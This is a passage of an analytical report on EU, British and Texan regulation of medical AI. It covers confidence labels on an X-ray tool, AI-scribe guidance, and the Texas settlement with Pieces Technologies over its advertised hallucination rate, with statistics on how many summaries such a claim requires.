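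Article 15 gives makers more freedom to report averages, because it refers to the "relevant accuracy metrics" without listing them. A maker could declare overall accuracy, or the shares of diseased and healthy patients whom the tool classifies correctly. All these figures can be high even when the confidence label is misleading.

Article 14 is unusual because it names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The system must help the people overseeing it stay aware of this tendency, and enable them to understand the system's limitations and to override it or decide not to use it. A maker might comply by adding a warning about overreliance to the training materials, though the doctors in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice despite their training. Removing the X-ray tool's "certain" label would probably help more than a warning.

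The act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The X-ray tool's log might contain the time, the software version, the reading and the label. The US reports on TruDi lack this kind of record. But a wrong reading would look like any other "certain" result in the log unless someone added the patient's final diagnosis.

Article 73 adds little for medical devices. Its general definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, but for AI devices the reporting duty covers only infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include a tool unlawfully discriminating against an ethnic group. This is meant to avoid two reports about the same injury, since Article 87 of the device law already covers physical harm. A confident but wrong reading would therefore fall under Article 87, with the limits described above.

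### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to reach medical devices in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later.

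| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content reaches systems that were on sale before 2 August 2026 |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules limiting duplicate duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale |
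| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 13 to 15, start for AI medical devices |

The postponement doesn't cover Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies AI devices as high-risk was postponed, so Article 73 probably has no practical effect on devices yet.

A device already on sale when the new duties start in 2028 can stay on the market without meeting them, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the X-ray tool went on sale in 2027, its maker could still sell it unchanged in 2029 without following Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on sale. This may include tools made for public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

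Two smaller duties are already in force. Companies and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, although the omnibus makes clear they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a form software can read, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. This could cover some scribes and summarisers. The mark would identify a note as AI-written but wouldn't show whether an examination recorded in it took place.

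Standards could make the later duties more precise. A product that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on companies' quality management. The rest are still in development, so they could still include a test of stated confidence.

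### The proposal to move devices out of the AI Act's main rules

The duties due to take effect in 2028 may never apply in their present form to medical devices. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, which includes medical devices. Only a few of the act's provisions apply to products under Section B, and lawmakers have to write any further AI requirements into the product laws themselves.

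During the omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the laws on medical devices and other products. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of rules to apply to devices. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reported in May that the Council's position had prevailed. In the final text, the European Union moved only machinery to Section B and ordered the Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements, including those on monitoring and incident reports, to machinery law by August 2028.

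The question has come up again in a separate reform of device law. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, the Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025, and it would also change the AI Act's list of product laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says the plan would make the device rules the primary framework for AI devices. The proposal had no impact assessment because it would keep the key features of the existing law, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

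Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning is relevant to the X-ray tool because a notified body is the outsider best placed to ask about the "certain" label before sale. The vote doesn't change the law, since Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

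The omnibus could also narrow the duties without moving devices to Section B, because it allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product law gives equivalent or better protection. For confidence labels, the Commission would have to decide whether the product law's duty to state "the limits of accuracy" protects patients as well as Article 13's duty to help users interpret the output. The two duties are similar for a tool that only gives a diagnosis, but if the tool also grades its own certainty, Article 13 is the stronger basis for demanding an explanation of the grade.

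### British guidance on AI scribes

Neither EU law applies in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland still follows EU device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces British device rules, which derive from older EU directives and put much medical software in class I.

Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, software that only turns speech into text is unlikely to be a medical device, but a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation is likely to be one. Suppliers should register such scribes with the MHRA as class I devices or higher. Suppliers and NHS organisations also have to follow clinical safety standards that require them to identify hazards and record how they will control them. Clinicians are expected to review the notes before relying on them.

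The distinction between transcribing and summarising is sensible, because summarising creates more opportunities to add false information or omit something. But the manufacturer of a class I device normally declares that its own product complies, and no notified body or equivalent checks the declaration, so registration is not an approval. A registered scribe could still record an examination that never took place, as some of the scribes approved in Ontario did.

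The hazard records are more promising. An NHS trust could list invented examinations as a hazard, check a sample of notes against recordings, and require the supplier to mark sentences that the transcript doesn't support. This would depend heavily on the trust's staff and budget, and would be harder for a small general practice than for a large hospital.

Doctors, patients and carers can report a suspected problem with a device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. A patient who reads in her record that she had an examination she doesn't remember could report it. The scheme is useful for catching scribes' errors because the patient was in the room. It is less useful for the X-ray tool, because it may be months before either the doctor or the patient recognises its confident errors.

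Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. These include reporting serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and reporting significant upward trends. The duties are similar enough to the EU's that the X-ray tool would expose the same weakness.

The MHRA uses a programme called AI Airlock to study problems that its rules don't handle well. Companies test their products under the regulator's supervision, and both learn what evidence the rules should require. The products chosen for the second round in 2025 included AI note-taking software. These trials could produce a good method for counting the sentences such software invents, but they place no duty on companies outside the programme. In September 2025, the MHRA also set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare, and its advice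 is due in 2026.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The device industry argues that existing law already covers the risks. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

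This argument has some merit, because general duties can cover failures that lawmakers didn't foresee. The X-ray tool's label arguably breaches three of them, since it hides a remaining risk, may mislead users and leaves the instructions inadequate. A notified body could ask for the error rate among "certain" readings and refuse a certificate without waiting for 2028. A legal calibration requirement might also backfire, because a tool could comply by giving every reading the same confidence.

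The opposing argument is that none of these duties is aimed at what a tool reports about itself. Makers must state how accurate the tool is about patients and must report harm, but neither duty requires them to compare the tool's confidence with its results. In the omnibus, the European Union justifies the AI Act's separate requirements by listing risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. Misplaced confidence could count as a lack of transparency, but the list doesn't name it. Enforcement also depends on what inspectors look for. Under the present text, one notified body could ask only for an X-ray tool's average accuracy while another asked for the same tool's accuracy at each level of confidence, and both could defend their approach.

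The second argument is more convincing about what the law guarantees, and the first about what a determined authority could already do. Closing the gap may not require a new article, because the Commission could use its guidance on monitoring, due by September 2027, to ask makers whose tools express confidence to report how often readings at each confidence level are right, and how well confidence separates right readings from wrong ones. The X-ray tool would fail both checks, and its maker could run them on the study data it already used to calculate the 90%.

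## A company's advertised hallucination rate and the Texas settlement

Hospitals often first learn how reliable a tool is from the company that sells it. If the company advertises an error rate lower than the true rate, a hospital may buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and its doctors may check less of the output. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over an allegation that it had understated its error rate in this way.

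Pieces' software summarises hospital patients' records and drafts notes about them. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024). The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Attorney General's office concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Its announcement did not include a corrected rate or an explanation of how investigators had tested the figures.

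### What the company advertised

Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000. By the time of the settlement, the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate referred to summaries and was accurate, no more than about 54 of them would have contained a severe hallucination.

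The company had published a much higher figure a year earlier. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients within seven months of going live. The company reported a hallucination rate of "<.001" in the headline and a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% in the text. These figures agree, because 0.001 is 0.1%, or 1 per 1,000. The later figure of 0.001% is a hundred times lower. The company said in 2023 that its rate was improving rapidly, which could explain the difference. Someone could also have confused the fraction with a percentage, though the company's use of "1 per 100,000" makes a simple typing error less likely.

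In the 2023 announcement, a hospital executive cited the low percentage of edits by clinicians as evidence of the software's quality. A low percentage is weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors who accept a summary without checking it don't edit it either. Some of the advertising could have encouraged doctors not to check. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* quotes a promise that Pieces would summarise, chart and draft notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

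### The agreement and the company's reply

Pieces paid no fine under the settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance" that the two sides submitted to a Texas district court for approval in late August 2024. According to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024), it lasts until 2029 and allows the state to monitor compliance periodically.

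WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* describes three main duties the settlement places on Pieces. When Pieces advertises a measure of its output, it must either clearly disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or how it tests them. It must also tell customers about the data or models behind its products, their intended use, and any limitations it knows of or could reasonably discover, including risks of injury to patients.

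The first duty would let a hospital see how the company defines "severe" and judge whether the definition suits its patients. But the company can use an auditor instead of making this disclosure, so a hospital could see the auditor's approval without learning the definition. The published terms also set no maximum error rate and no minimum number of summaries to check.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it says covers only how the company reports hallucination rates, does not mention the safety of its products, and involves no evidence of a risk to the public. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*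 (2024) also reports the company's argument that the industry has no common system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, so Pieces spent several years building its own.

The company is right that the agreement doesn't establish wrongdoing. Its objection about safety is less convincing, because the agreement requires the company to disclose the risk of physical injury from inaccurate output. The lack of a common grading system may explain how an honest company and a sceptical investigator could disagree about the hallucination rate. It is also a reason to publish the rate together with its definition.

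### Why the claim needs 300,000 checked summaries

A rate this low is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is p and someone checks n randomly chosen summaries. The chance of finding no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ 3 / p approximately.

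Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claimed rate of 1 per 100,000, the checkers must review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they find one, they need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630,000. The company's 2023 figure of 1 per 1,000 would have required only 3,000 summaries with no severe errors.

If a company checks 100,000 summaries and finds no hallucinations, the rule of three supports advertising a rate below 3 per 100,000, but not a rate below 1 per 100,000.

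Pieces had produced enough summaries to sample 300,000, but having clinicians check that many would be expensive. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the hallucinations in one AI summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Checking only for severe errors would be quicker, but at five minutes per summary it would still take one person more than 12 years.

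Studies in hospitals are far too small to test such a claim. Stanford's trial of AI discharge summaries involved only 11 physicians over ten weeks (Stanford University, 2026). They graded 100 summaries and found no likely severe harm, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000.

A hospital could show that the advertised rate is wrong much more easily than it could confirm it. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, a hospital that checked 1,000 random summaries would have only about a 1% chance of finding a severe error and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding two or more, so finding two would be strong evidence against the claim. But a hospital that generates 50,000 summaries a year would need six years to confirm the rate, even if it checked every summary, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

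### How the definition and the checker change the rate

The word "severe" can affect the rate more than any improvement in the software. The table uses invented numbers to show how four definitions would apply to the same 100,000 summaries. Each definition is stricter than the one before, and no summary contains more than one error.

| A hallucination counts as severe if | Summaries affected | Rate |
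|---|---|---|
| It could affect diagnosis or treatment | 400 | 1 in 250 |
| A doctor would also be unlikely to notice it | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most reviewers would also expect substantial harm | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| It also caused the patient serious harm | 0 | None found |

The last definition would measure the software poorly, because the software's score would improve when a doctor corrected an error before it caused harm. The second definition also depends on doctors, though there are good reasons to consider whether they would notice an error. Abridge, which sells a competing product, treats unsupported statements that affect care as most severe when they are subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose. It may grade an error as less severe if a clinician would easily recognise it.

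Bednarczyk and 13 co-authors (2026) developed a framework for separately assessing how often an error occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect. A hospital with hurried doctors can then give more weight to errors that are hard to detect. A single "severe hallucination rate" combines these judgments, so readers can't see them individually.

None of these definitions covers omissions, which made up most of the major errors when Tortus AI checked 450 notes. The company found about 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes, or 82 major errors per 100 notes with omissions included. The hallucination rate falls to 0.65% if the same hallucinations are divided by the number of sentences instead of notes. An advertised rate therefore means little unless the company states what it counted and what it divided by.

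The result also depends on who does the grading. In the Stanford trial, two investigators overruled a physician's rating of moderate harm. A sample of 300,000 supports a claim of 1 per 100,000 only if it contains no severe errors, so a single changed rating like that could decide whether the claim is supported.

Pieces used software to reduce the work of checking summaries. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its system selects random summaries and that an "adversarial AI", a second model that looks for faults, compares them with the medical records. Summaries with a possible severe hallucination then get further review. Random selection is a sound basis for estimating a rate, and automatic screening may be the only practical way to check so many summaries, but the reviewers never see errors that the second model misses.

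The table shows the effect of missed errors, assuming the checks find no severe hallucinations.

| Share of severe errors the checker catches | Summaries needed to support 1 per 100,000 | Rate that 300,000 summaries would support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | Below 1 in 80,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | Below 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 3,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

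A company could estimate the first column by planting known errors in a set of summaries and counting how many the checker catches. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since a program that spots an invented amputation may still miss a wrong dose. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same developer. Mendel's program tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations in the UMass Amherst study, but false alarms are a smaller problem because a clinician who reviews the flagged summaries can reject them.

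### After the settlement

Smarter Technologies, a company that automates hospital billing and related work, bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its technology in a new product, SmarterNotes. By then, Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million documents, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*.

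In its announcement, Smarter Technologies described the product as "ensuring every note is accurate". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than 1 error per 100,000, but it contains no measurement, so the duty to define and explain a metric probably would not apply to it, even if the agreement binds the new owner. The ban on unsubstantiated claims could still apply. A rule that applies only to numbers gives companies a reason to make vague claims instead, which would leave hospitals with less to check.

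Pieces said that the state could end the agreement on request as early as one year after it took effect, but the state does not appear to have done so. Texas has continued to use the same consumer protection law against technology companies. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes suits against Hisense over data collection by its smart televisions and against TikTok over videos shown to minors. Neither suit concerns the accuracy of medical AI, and the Pieces agreement remains the clearest example of a state challenging an advertised hallucination rate.

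### What consumer protection law can reach

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act prohibits false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. The attorney general can base a case on either the act's list of specific practices or its general prohibition, according to *Texas*, a legal handbook chapter on the act. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) puts the maximum civil penalty at $10,000 per violation. Because Pieces settled, no court decided whether its advertising broke the law.

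The act covers a company's claims about its product, whether or not the product is a medical device. This matters most for software exempt from device rules, because hospitals have to rely on the vendor's figures. Ontario similarly relied on vendors' signed statements when it approved AI scribes. An attorney general can demand the evidence behind a vendor's figures, even when the customer is a hospital rather than an ordinary consumer. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) points out that many other states have similar laws. Those states could therefore bring similar cases without passing a new law on AI.

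However, this kind of enforcement usually comes late. Texas announced its settlement more than a year after Pieces celebrated its millionth summary, and hospitals had been using the software throughout. The law also depends on the company making a claim. The state has much less to challenge if a vendor never measures its hallucination rate and advertises only that its software saves time.

Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to an error about one patient. Suppose a summary states "no known drug allergies" for a woman whose old notes record a severe reaction to penicillin. That sentence is a false statement about her, not an advertisement for the software, and the vendor's advertised average hallucination rate may still be accurate. The state might have a case if the software labelled every summary "verified", because the label would be a general claim about the product. But her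 doctor can't tell from an average, even an honest one, that her summary contains an error. The agreement with Pieces requires warnings in the documentation customers receive, but the doctor would need a warning beside the sentence about allergies.
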